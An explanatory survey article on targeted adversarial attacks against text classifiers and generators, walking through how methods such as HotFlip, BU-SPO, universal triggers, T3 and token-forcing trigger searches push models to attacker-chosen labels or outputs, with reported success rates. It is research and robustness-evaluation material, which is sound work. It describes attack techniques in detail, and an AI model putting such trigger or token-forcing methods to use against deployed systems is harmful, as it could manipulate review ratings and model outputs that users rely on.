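# Targeted adversarial attacks on text classifiers and text generators: how they are designed and how often they succeed

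## What a targeted attack on a text model is

A text classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. A text generator, such as a translation system, summariser or large language model, writes text. An adversarial example is an input built to make a model fail, and an adversarial attack is a procedure for finding one. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an output beforehand and succeeds only if the model gives that output. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output.

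The idea is older than current models. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes work from 2004 on the linear classifiers inside spam filters. It also describes how two groups independently discovered in 2013 that attackers could fool neural networks by following gradients, which measure how a model's output shifts as each number in its input changes slightly. Attacks on neural text models came a few years later, and surveys disagree about who made the first one. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) credits Jia and Liang, who attacked reading-comprehension models in 2017. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) credits Papernot and colleagues, who published in 2016.

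Wang and colleagues also describe a motive for such attacks. Apps turn customers' reviews into recommendation scores, so anyone who can alter the reviews can smear a competitor or promote shoddy goods. Suppose a booking site uses a classifier to predict a restaurant review's rating, from one star to five. A diner complains that the soup was cold and the waiter rude, and the classifier correctly predicts one star. An attacker with a stake in the restaurant, who can edit the text before it reaches the classifier, wants the classifier to predict five stars while the review still reads as a complaint.

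### The definition

Here $x$ is the original review, $y$ is its correct label (one star), $x'$ is the edited review and $f$ is the classifier. The classifier labels the original correctly, so $f(x) = y$. An untargeted attack looks for an $x'$ with $f(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack fixes a label $t$ other than $y$, here five stars, and looks for an $x'$ with $f(x') = t$. Both usually require $x'$ to stay close to $x$. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write this condition as $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $D$ measures the difference between the two inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small limit. Without it, the attacker could replace the complaint with a rave, and five stars would be the correct label.

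A classifier gives each label a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A targeted attack minimizes a loss, a number that is small when the model is close to giving the target. For the review, a natural loss is $-\log p(t)$, where $p(t)$ is the probability of five stars given the edited text. The loss falls as that probability rises. An untargeted attack, as Wang and colleagues describe it, lowers the score of the correct label, whichever other label gains.

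*Security Matters* (2018) notes that an early taxonomy used "targeted" for an attack on a particular input, whereas the word now means an attack that seeks a particular output. NIST uses something like the older sense in "targeted poisoning", which means tampering with training data so that the model fails on a few selected samples.

### Two labels, five labels, a thousand

If the booking site used only thumbs up and thumbs down, targeted and untargeted attacks would be the same. The two probabilities add up to one, so lowering the probability of "down" raises the probability of "up" by the same amount. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) makes this point about spam filters and malware detectors, which mostly have two labels.

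With five labels, an untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any of the four wrong ones, while a targeted attack must produce a specific one. The difference in difficulty is larger than that count suggests because some wrong labels are easier to reach than others. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) observe in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that an untargeted attack moves toward the nearest decision boundary, the line at which the model switches from one label to another. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022), for example, untargeted attacks on pictures of cats tended to produce the label "dog". By the same logic, an untargeted attack on a one-star review should usually change the label to two stars, which counts as a success but is almost useless to the attacker. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the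 Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021) raises the same objection about a classifier that mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman.

The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports, again for images, that turning a dog into another dog is easier than turning perfume into a padlock. One way to account for this is to try every wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives results for the easiest target (best case), a random target (average case) and the hardest target (worst case). For the review, the best case is probably two stars and the worst case probably five. A best-case targeted result is close to an untargeted one, because an untargeted attacker can also run several targeted attacks and keep the one that needed the smallest change, as *Adversarial Example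 Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes.

Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the targeted success rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate when both attacks use the same texts, the same limits and equally good searches. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) found that most text attacks were untargeted and suggested this was because targeted attacks typically require knowledge of the model's parameters. But *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) had already described a targeted attack that used only the model's answers and confidence scores. The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the attack changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts" and vice versa. Later papers have continued to use untargeted attacks. *Towards Improving Adversarial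 Training of NLP Models* (2021) uses them because they are easier, and *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), which attacks language models used as classifiers, counts any change of label as a success.

### What an attacker can ask for

The smallest target an attacker can set is a label, chosen from five options or from a thousand. With a text generator, the attacker can aim for more. Suppose the booking site also uses a language model to summarise each restaurant's reviews. The attacker might want a keyword such as "delicious" to appear somewhere in the summary and leave the rest to the model. Roth and colleagues' running example also targets a keyword. Changing one digit of a temperature in an English sentence made a machine translator write "22°C" in the German, a figure with no basis in the source.

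The attacker can also require an exact output, such as a summary that reads "Best noodles in town" and nothing else. These models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences of ten tokens, compared with five possible star ratings. The count overstates the difficulty, since a model is already far more likely to produce some sentences than others, but it shows how much more the attacker is specifying. Searching for an input that makes a language model produce a given sequence is called token forcing. A softer version fixes only the opening of the reply and lets the model continue from there. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a toolkit for such searches, accepts either a class or a desired output prefix as the target.

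A target can be a described behaviour, such as "the summary recommends the restaurant", which constrains the whole reply without requiring any particular word. Thousands of replies would satisfy it. Success is harder to check than with a label, keyword or exact string, which a program can simply look up or compare, because a judge has to decide whether a paragraph amounts to a recommendation. The judge may be a rule, another model or a person. Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolkit includes losses based on a language model's verdict, so the judge can guide the search as well as assess the result.

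The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks is less settled for generators than for classifiers. Roth and colleagues found no standard goals for attacks on generators and borrowed the terms from classification. Their list of targeted goals includes changing one output token to any other token, and changing every output token. Both goals only require tokens to differ from the originals, so neither is targeted in the strict sense, where the attacker chooses the output.

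### Why text is harder to attack than images

An attacker can use the gradient to shift every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, and the result is still an image. A text model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers, but a slightly shifted embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. Attackers therefore use the gradient to choose which tokens to swap in. If $e$ is the embedding of the current token, $e'$ that of a candidate replacement and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $e$, the product $g \cdot (e' - e)$ estimates how much the swap would change the loss. One backward pass through the model is enough to score every candidate. The estimate assumes the loss is linear, which it rarely is, so a common method uses it to shortlist candidates and then runs the model on each of them. Roth and colleagues describe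 one such method from 2020.

Edits to text also can't be hidden the way pixel noise can, because two texts "cannot be truly indistinguishable without being the same" (*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to TextAttack, a widely used library of text attacks; "NLP" is natural language processing). Researchers settle for edits that leave the text looking like the original, such as typos, or meaning the same thing, such as paraphrases.

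Meaning is the harder of the two to preserve. Zhang and colleagues point out that deleting a negation reverses the sentiment of a sentence, whereas changing one pixel doesn't turn a cat into another animal. If the diner wrote "not worth the money" and the attacker deletes "not", the model is right to predict a higher rating. Counting changed words does not help, because one changed word may be a synonym or an opposite. Distance between embeddings is also unreliable, because words that occur in similar contexts, such as "fast" and "slow", have similar embeddings. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to move synonyms together and merely related words apart. Alzantot and colleagues used such embeddings to choose replacements. In one film review they changed "terrible" to "horrific" and "horrifying", along with two other words, and a sentiment classifier went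 from 78% confident that the review was negative to 60% confident that it was positive.

### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) splits every text attack into four parts. The goal function determines whether the output counts as a success and scores how close a failed attempt came. The transformation generates possible changes, such as swapping a word for a neighbour. The constraints reject changes that break the rules. The search method picks which of the remaining changes to try, and in what order. In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), the transformation and constraints together define a search space, within which the search method looks for a success.

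The scheme makes it easy to see how little separates many attacks. Roth and colleagues adopted it for their survey because many algorithms differ in a single part. Replace the goal function and an attack on a classifier becomes an attack on a translator. When Morris and colleagues filed sixteen published attacks this way, only one had targeted classification among its goals. (They entered Alzantot and colleagues' attack as untargeted, although its algorithm takes a target label as input.)

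More recent work on language models has changed what fills the slots. Instead of editing an existing text, the attacker often adds a short string to it, a trigger, which goes by the name of suffix when it sits at the end. Ben-Tov and Sharif define the best trigger $z^*$ as

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z \in Z} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M(p_i \oplus z \oplus s_i),\, t_i\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $L$ the loss and $t_i$ the target for input $i$. $\oplus$ joins strings, so the trigger sits between a fixed beginning $p_i$ and a fixed end $s_i$, either of which may be empty. With $N = 1$ the attacker wants a trigger for one review, and with a larger $N$ a single phrase that works when pasted into many. The constraints are now built into $Z$, the set of permitted triggers.

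| Part | Word-swap attack (Alzantot and colleagues) | Trigger search (Ben-Tov and Sharif) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Raise the probability of the chosen label until it comes out on top | Lower the loss between the model's output and the target |
| Allowed changes | Replace a word with a near neighbour in embedding space | Fill a reserved slot with tokens |
| Constraints | The new word suits its context; at most 20% of a film review's words change | Limits on length or vocabulary; sometimes a score for fluency |
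| Search method | Breed a population of 60 edited texts for up to 20 rounds | Gradient-guided swaps, optimisation on embeddings, or random and genetic search |

In word-swap attacks, the constraints protect the meaning of the original text. Trigger attacks don't need such constraints unless the attacker wants them, and a trigger may be gibberish. An attack's stealth is how well it avoids notice by a reader or an automatic filter. Researchers often approximate stealth with similarity scores or with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. Roth and colleagues note that loosening the constraints raises the success rate but lowers the quality of the adversarial examples.

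### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on a model they control and then tries it on the target model. This requires little or no interaction with the target.

NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, in which the model returns its confidence or logits with each answer, and decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the final label. The difference matters especially for targeted attacks. An attacker who wants a five-star label and can see scores can keep an edit that raises the five-star probability from 1% to 4%. With only labels, the attacker learns nothing until the label changes, and a change from one star to two is weak evidence of progress toward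 five. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* presents an attack that uses only the model's labels and fifty sample texts.

Sources differ on how to classify attacks with access to a model's logits. NIST calls them black-box, while *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists logits among the partial knowledge that makes an attack "gray-box".

### Counting successes

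The basic measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{inputs on which the attack met its goal}}{\text{inputs attacked}}$$

An attack's success rate depends on which inputs are counted. TextAttack's guide describes a run of one attack on 200 film reviews. The classifier got 43 of them wrong before the attack, so the attack was run only on the other 157. It flipped the label on 128 of those, a success rate of 81.5%. Dividing by all 200 reviews would have given 64%, and also counting the 43 original mistakes as successes would have given 85.5%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must be one that the model classifies correctly.

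The success rate of a targeted attack must also exclude inputs that already produce the target. If the booking site's model gives five stars to 40 of 200 reviews before any attack, leaving those reviews in would give a five-star attack a 20% success rate before it changed anything.

Many papers instead report accuracy under attack, the share of all inputs that the model still gets right. In the guide's example, accuracy falls from 78.5% to 14.5% (29/200). For untargeted attacks, the success rate can be calculated from these figures as one minus the ratio of accuracy after the attack to accuracy before it: 1 − 14.5/78.5 = 81.5%. The success rate of a targeted attack can't be calculated this way. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that cuts a model's accuracy to 2% within 20 queries on the task of judging whether one sentence follows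 from another. That is a very strong untargeted result, but it doesn't show how often the attacker could have obtained one particular wrong answer. Even when the target and denominator are clear, a success rate depends on how many attempts each input received and on who judged the outputs.

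## Laboratory attacks that force a classifier to a chosen label

An attacker can turn most untargeted attacks on classifiers into targeted ones by changing how the search scores an edit and when it stops. The success rate falls by anywhere from nothing to more than half, depending on the classifier, the label and the quality of the search.

### Redirecting a word-substitution attack

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, made these changes to their own attack, BU-SPO. It is a black-box attack that reads the classifier's confidence scores. For each word in a text it collects substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms, and HowNet, which groups words by shared units of meaning. If WordNet has a synonym for a two-word phrase, the attack replaces the phrase whole, so "high school" can become "secondary school" but not "tall school". It scores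 each substitute by how far it lowers the probability of the correct label $y$:

$$I = P(y \mid X) - P(y \mid X')$$

Here $X$ is the original text and $X'$ the text with one word swapped. The attack keeps the best substitute for each word and tries each of these swaps alone. If none changes the label, it keeps the most damaging swap, tries it together with each of the others, and continues adding swaps this way, up to 20. A refined version, BU-SPOF, picks the edited text closest in meaning to the original from all those that succeed in the same round, as measured by a sentence-similarity model.

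In the targeted version, the score is the gain in the probability of the target label $t$,

$$I = P(t \mid X') - P(t \mid X),$$

and the search stops only when $t$ is the classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier gives the cold-soup review a 90% chance of one star and a 0.4% chance of five. One swap cuts the one-star probability to 40% and lifts two stars to 55%, leaving five stars at 0.4%. Another cuts one star only to 80% but lifts five stars to 10%. The untargeted attack prefers the first swap (a drop of 50 points against 10) and stops there, because two stars has won. The targeted attack prefers the second (a gain of 9.6 points against none) and carries on.

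Yang and colleagues also let BU-SPO replace a named person, place or organisation with another of the same type, and the targeted version uses the name that is most frequent in the target category. This probably helps the attack a good deal, but it weakens the claim that the text keeps its meaning, since changing the company in a news story changes what the story is about.

They tested both versions on AG's News, a dataset of short news stories in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The classifiers were a convolutional network that reads words, another that reads characters, and an LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time. The table also includes PWWS, an older attack that replaces words with WordNet synonyms in a fixed order. The averages are over the four target categories.

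| Attack | Classifier | Untargeted success | Targeted success, average | Hardest and easiest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BU-SPOF | Word network | 93.4% | 93.5% | 91.1%, 95.6% |
| BU-SPOF | Character network | 91.5% | 77.3% | 66.0%, 96.1% |
| BU-SPOF | LSTM | 89.1% | 90.5% | 88.8%, 91.3% |
| PWWS | Word network | 85.5% | 78.5% | 70.4%, 87.2% |
| PWWS | Character network | 75.5% | 49.5% | 32.6%, 81.8% |
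| PWWS | LSTM | 79.9% | 77.8% | 72.3%, 81.3% |

Requiring a particular label lowers the weaker attack's success rate more than the stronger one's, and both rates fall most on the character network. On that network, BU-SPOF also needed more swaps, averaging 9.1 to push a story into "world" compared with 3.6 when any wrong label would do, and these stories average only 38 words.

On the LSTM, BU-SPOF's targeted average is higher than its untargeted rate, so the two attacks must have differed in the texts they used or in how well they searched. The target-category names may help, or the new score may lead to edits that the old one missed. The targeted average may also be too high. Yang and colleagues define a target as a label other than the true one, but they do not say how they treated the stories that already belonged to each target category, about a quarter of the total. If those counted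 as successes, excluding them would lower the average from 66.0% to about 55%.

When a search stops after 20 swaps without success, a successful edit may also still exist. How close a greedy search comes to the best possible edit is a theoretical question.

### Letting chance into the search

*Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) can insert and delete words as well as replace them, and it can make changes that look bad at first. At each step it replaces a word with probability 0.6, inserts one with probability 0.2, or deletes one with probability 0.2. It picks the position at random, favouring words whose removal most lowers the correct label's logit. New words come from a language model's guesses for the gap and, for replacements, also from the old word's neighbours in embedding space.

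The attack then decides whether to keep the edit, using a standard sampling rule called Metropolis-Hastings. The rule needs a score for each text:

$$\pi(x') \propto R(x') + \lambda\, \mathrm{Sem}(x', x)$$

$\mathrm{Sem}$ measures similarity to the original, $\lambda$ sets its weight, and $R$ is $1 - F_y(x')$, where $F_y$ is the probability of the correct label. The chance of accepting an edit is

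$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x')}{\pi(x)} \cdot \frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is now the current text and $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from it. Edits that raise the score usually get through, and some that lower it do too, which lets the search back out of dead ends. With $K$ labels, Ni and colleagues stop increasing $R$ once $F_y$ falls to $1/K$. Below that point some other label must be ahead, so the search can concentrate on staying close to the original.

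For the targeted version, they replace $1 - F_y(x')$ with $F_t(x')$, the probability of the target label. They describe no other change, but the cap on $R$ seems to need one too. With the original cap, a text would get the maximum $R$ for landing on any wrong label. Capping $R$ once the target's probability reaches $1/K$ would not work either, because with six labels, another label can easily be more likely than a target at 20%. The target is certain to be the most likely label only when its probability is above 50%.

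On a dataset of short texts that express one of six emotions, the untargeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of texts against a classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classification. Ni and colleagues report that the targeted version beat the PWWS attack on the same data. Against the BERT classifier, the targeted attack produced lower-quality text than the untargeted one, with a perplexity of 299 compared with 229 and a rate of added grammatical errors of 0.22 compared with 0.10. The untargeted attack took 120 seconds per text, while PWWS took 0.7.

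### Pushing a text toward the right answer

The label an attacker chooses can also be the correct one. Lepekhin and Sharoff (2021), in *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres*, trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, to sort English and Russian texts into ten genres, such as news, legal text and fiction. Their targeted attack started from misclassified texts and pushed them to the correct genre, while their untargeted attack started from correctly classified texts and looked for any wrong genre.

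The targeted and untargeted attacks both used TextFooler, a black-box method that ranks words by how much the prediction changes when each is removed, then replaces the important ones with neighbours in embedding space. The targeted version picks the replacement that most raises the probability of the correct genre. With 50 neighbours per word, it succeeded on 37.2% of the misclassified English texts and 59.3% of the Russian ones. The untargeted attack, run on the correctly classified texts, succeeded on 35.8% of the English texts and 51.4% of the Russian ones.

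On English texts, the targeted attack succeeded slightly more often than the untargeted one, changing the labels of 254 out of about 680 texts (37%) compared with 453 out of about 1,260 (36%). Lepekhin and Sharoff call targeted attacks considerably harder because they compare the number of changed labels, not the rate. The targeted attack probably did this well because it started from texts the classifier had already mislabelled and aimed for the correct genre. Classifiers often have low confidence in their mistakes, and the correct genre may well be the second most probable label. The result is therefore little evidence of how hard it is to push a confident classifier to an unlikely label, but it shows how easily small changes in wording reverse this classifier's decisions, including its mistakes.

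### HotFlip: estimating a swap from the gradient

All these attacks run the classifier on every edit they consider. White-box attackers can avoid most of that work with the estimate described in the previous section, which multiplies the change in embedding by the gradient of the loss. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced this method in *HotFlip* for classifiers that read characters.

They represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one at that character's place in the alphabet. Swapping character $a$ for character $b$ moves the one from place $a$ to place $b$, so the estimated change in the loss $L$ is

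$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

The model converts a one-hot vector to an embedding by looking up a row of a table, so by the chain rule $\partial L / \partial x_b = g \cdot e_b$, where $e_b$ is the embedding of $b$ and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the current embedding. The one-hot estimate for replacing $a$ with $b$, $\partial L / \partial x_b - \partial L / \partial x_a$, therefore equals the embedding version, $g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, checking every swap exactly would take 13,800 runs of the model, while HotFlip estimates all of them from one forward and one backward pass. An untargeted attack picks the swap with the largest estimated increase in the loss on the correct label, and a targeted attack picks the one with the largest estimated decrease in the loss on the target label.

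The estimate can rank candidates wrongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that embeddings have two coordinates, that "cold" sits at $(0, 0)$, and that near it the loss for five stars is

$$L(a, b) = 3 - a + \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 - b$$

At "cold" the loss is 3 and the gradient is $(-1, -1)$. Take two candidates, "chilly" at $(2, 0)$ and "cool" at $(0, 1)$.

| Candidate | Estimated change | Estimated loss | True loss |
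|---|---|---|---|
| "chilly" | $(-1)(2) + (-1)(0) = -2$ | 1 | $3 - 2 + 2 - 0 = 3$ |
| "cool" | $(-1)(0) + (-1)(1) = -1$ | 2 | $3 - 0 + 0 - 1 = 2$ |

The estimate favours "chilly", but replacing "cold" with it doesn't lower the loss. The loss falls for the first half of the move from "cold" to "chilly", then rises back to its starting value. The gradient gives only the slope at "cold", so the estimate misses the rise. Errors like this are common because swapping one word for another is a long jump in embedding space.

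Ebrahimi and colleagues combined the estimate with a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising edited texts at each step. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, and it changed the label of 98.2% of stories on AG's News. In one published example, a single wrong letter made the classifier label a story about a township's centenary "science and technology" instead of "world", with 95% confidence. Yang and colleagues found "science and technology" the easiest category to reach on their character network, which may mean that such networks associate strange spellings and unusual words with technology news.

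The attack nearly failed when it replaced whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each substitute to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, and they did not replace very common words. Against a classifier of film-review sentiment, they found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. Because the classifier has two labels, this is also the targeted success rate. The constraints limited the attack most. Without them, changing "good" to "bad" would have counted as a success.

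### Optimising a mixture of words

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) also uses the gradient, but postpones the choice of words. It gives every position in the text an adjustable score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model receives an average of the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities. This average can change by any small amount, so ordinary gradient descent works on it.

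The trouble is that no one can type a blend. The Gumbel-softmax method reduces the mismatch by adding random noise to the scores and dividing by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$\tilde{\pi}_j = \frac{\exp((\theta_j + g_j)/T)}{\sum_v \exp((\theta_v + g_v)/T)}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the score for token $j$ and $g_j$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Picking the token with the largest noisy score is equivalent to drawing a token at random according to its probability. Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to this pick. If three tokens have noisy scores of 2.1, 1.9 and −0.3, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05. A temperature of 0.1 gives 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero, which is close to choosing the first token.

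Guo and colleagues minimise a sum of three terms. The first is a margin loss, which reaches zero once the correct label's logit is a set amount below the highest logit among the other labels. The second penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the third penalises drift from the original meaning. After the optimisation, they draw texts from the final word probabilities and test them one by one until the classifier mislabels one or they reach a limit. They need these tests because a text may still fail even when the blend of words it was drawn from succeeds.

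On AG's News, the attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, a success rate of about 97%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 3.0%; these have only two labels, so untargeted and targeted attacks are the same. Guo and colleagues ran only the untargeted form. Changing the margin loss to compare the target label with the highest-scoring other label, as T3 (described below) does, would aim the attack at a chosen label.

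### One trigger for every text

The attacks described so far run a new search for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string that causes a particular prediction when added to any input in a dataset. The search starts with arbitrary tokens and replaces them using HotFlip's estimates, summed over many inputs. The best token for the batch may not be the best for any single text. For example, over ten reviews, a token that lowers the loss by 0.3 on each is better than one that lowers it by 2.0 on one review and raises it by 0.5 on the other nine.

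Wallace and colleagues tested triggers on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Among pairs where it does, a trigger cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. There were two wrong labels, so this drop does not by itself show how often a trigger can force a chosen one. They did measure targeted success on reading comprehension, where the model answers a question by selecting a stretch of a passage. A trigger made the model give a phrase the attackers had chosen in answer to 72% of "why" questions. Wallace and colleagues built their triggers with full access to one model, but the triggers also worked on others.

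The T3 study later tried universal triggers on 1,000 reading-comprehension questions of all kinds, and they succeeded less often. BERT gave exactly the chosen answer 1.4% of the time, and BiDAF, an older model, did so 21.2% of the time. The tests used different questions, so these lower figures do not contradict the 72%, but they suggest that the 72% rate depends on a favourable type of question.

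The early triggers were also gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) presents triggers that read more naturally and still work, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) seeks the same for sentiment classifiers because simple checks can catch the older kind. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, showed that the weakness does not depend on particular words. They added one small vector to every token's embedding and cut a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 92.9% to 58.5%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. An attacker who can only submit text cannot add such a vector directly.

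### T3: adding a sentence to a review

The most thorough targeted test on a classifier is in *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019), which attacked models that predict a review's star rating from one to five. The target was five stars for reviews with fewer than three stars and one star for reviews with more than three, which is close to the hardest choice of target.

T3 adds a sentence to the front of the review and leaves the rest unchanged. It starts with a seed, usually a sentence copied from the review. The attack edits the seed using an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a sentence into numbers and rebuild it, by changing those numbers. The encoder follows the sentence's grammatical tree from the words up to the root. The decoder works back down the same tree and chooses a word at each point, which keeps the new sentence's structure close to the old one's.

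The attack looks for a small change $z^*$ to the seed's representation $z$ by minimising

$$\lVert z^* \rVert + c\, f(z + z^*)$$

where $c$ balances the size of the change against success. The function $f$ is a margin loss for the target label $t$:

$$f = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the logit of label $i$ when the classifier's input is the new sentence followed by the review. Suppose the logits for one to five stars are 4.0, 2.5, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The highest logit among the labels other than five stars is 4.0, for one star, so $f = 4.0 - (-0.5) = 4.5$. $f$ falls to zero when the five-star logit equals the highest of the others, and with $\kappa = 1$ the attack continues until the five-star logit is higher by 1. An untargeted attack on the same review has to close a gap of only 1.5, between one star and two.

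Choosing a word is a discrete decision with no useful gradient, so T3 uses a softmax whose temperature gradually falls during optimisation, much as Guo and colleagues do. It then picks the most likely word at each position.

T3 comes in two versions. The word-level version changes the numbers for each word separately. The sentence-level version changes only the numbers at the root of the tree, which represent the whole sentence, and the decoder then generates the words.

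The table gives success rates for the word-level version. Wang, Pei and colleagues attacked BERT and an older network, the self-attentive model (SAM). In the transfer tests, they used texts built on one model to attack the other. They adapted Seq2Sick from an attack originally meant for text generators.

| Attack | Access | BERT, targeted | BERT, untargeted | SAM, targeted | SAM, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
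| T3, word-level | White-box | 99.0% | 99.3% | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| Seq2Sick | White-box | 97.4% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 95.2% |
| T3, word-level | Transfer | 49.9% | 68.6% | 51.6% | 66.9% |
| Seq2Sick | Transfer | 21.8% | 51.0% | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| TextFooler | Black-box | 4.2% | 31.8% | 11.3% | 39.5% |

When the attacker has full access to the classifier, aiming for the far end of the rating scale lowers T3's success rate by about one percentage point or less. Without that access, the targeted success rate falls much further than the untargeted one. Text built on another model can still make the classifier err, but it is less likely to produce the intended rating.

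The last row needs more care because TextFooler normally edits the review itself, but here it could edit only the added sentence. The untargeted column may also overstate every attack's success. BERT gave the wrong rating to about 30% of the reviews before any attack, and Wang, Pei and colleagues do not say whether they excluded those reviews. If they included them, TextFooler's 31.8% would be barely above the error rate without an attack, and the gap between 31.8% and 4.2% would mostly reflect the classifier's own mistakes.

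Transfer also depends on how similar the two models are. When word-level texts built on one BERT classifier were tried on another with the same design but different weights, 82.0% got the target label with the sentence at the front of the review, 73.9% with it at the end and 67.8% with it in the middle. A booking site that had adapted a well-known public model could therefore be easier to attack than the 49.9% figure suggests.

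The sentence-level version was weaker. It reduced BERT's accuracy on the reviews to 36.3% and SAM's to 19.0%, while the word-level version reduced them to 0.7% and 3.3%. In the transfer test between the two BERT classifiers, the sentence-level version reached the target for only 21.7% of reviews when the sentence was placed at the front.

Wang, Pei and colleagues found, however, that readers preferred the sentence-level version of T3. They showed 28 crowd workers 600 pairs of attacked texts, built from the same originals, and asked which had better quality. For reviews, the sentence-level version got 65.67% of the votes and the word-level version got 34.33%. The workers never compared either version with the original, so the test doesn't show whether either would pass as normal. In a second test, people judged the sentiment of reviews correctly for 95% of the originals and 82% of the attacked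 reviews, with the same result for both versions of T3. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the extra length. Either way, some attacked reviews were harder for people to judge too, which makes fooling a classifier with them less impressive. Independent reader studies have since tested many other attacks.

In reading comprehension, the classifier's labels are the positions where an answer starts and ends. The T3 attack puts the chosen answer into a new sentence, adds that sentence to the end of the passage, and leaves the answer's words unedited. The word-level version made BERT give exactly the chosen answer to 43.4% of questions, and the sentence-level version did so for 32.1%. For BiDAF, the figures were 71.2% and 53.3%.

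In a looser version of the task, the attack picks a position and lets the words there vary. Starting this attack from a statement that echoed the question cut BERT's rate of exactly correct answers from 81.2% to 29.3%, whereas starting from a random sentence cut it only to 67.9%. Much of the attack's strength therefore comes from planting a sentence that looks like an answer. The tree also made the attack stronger, since BiDAF answered 15.0% of questions correctly under the word-level attack with the tree, but 51.3% when Wang, Pei and colleagues replaced the tree with an ordinary autoencoder that handles words in sequence.

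### Newer attacks on older classifiers

Chen and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a copy of BERT to attack a classifier. They train only one small layer, about 0.6 million of the model's 109.5 million parameters. During training, the model replaces tokens at random positions, and its reward is the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct answer. During an attack, it picks the three most influential tokens and tries up to 40 replacements for each.

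Chen and colleagues' attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, reduced the accuracy of BERT classifiers to 2.03%, 0.90% and 0.80% on three test sets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It used 13 to 16 queries per text on average and changed 3% to 5% of the tokens. Without training, the same attacker reduced accuracy to 5.73%, 3.00% and 2.10%, so most of the damage does not depend on the reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets are modest in size and that the method does not require the edited text to be grammatical.

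These results are all untargeted. In the paper's example, a one-character edit moved the classifier from 92% confidence that the sentence follows to 58% confidence in the neutral label, but forcing the contradiction label might have been much harder. Rewarding a rise in the target label's probability, as BU-SPO does, would make the attack targeted, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

The 2025 attack on language models used as classifiers, mentioned earlier, is untargeted too, so the targeted success rates here come from convolutional networks, LSTMs and relatives of BERT that researchers trained for a single task. These rates do not predict how often an attacker could choose the answer of a large language model that reads its list of labels in a prompt. That model may have learned from far more varied text, and it can reply with something not on the list.

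The targeted tests also don't include a defender who adapts to the attack. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their character-level classifier on texts altered by HotFlip, the attack's untargeted success rate fell from 98.2% to 69.3%. The targeted success rates for BU-SPO, Fraud's Bargain Attack and T3 all come from tests on classifiers without such training.

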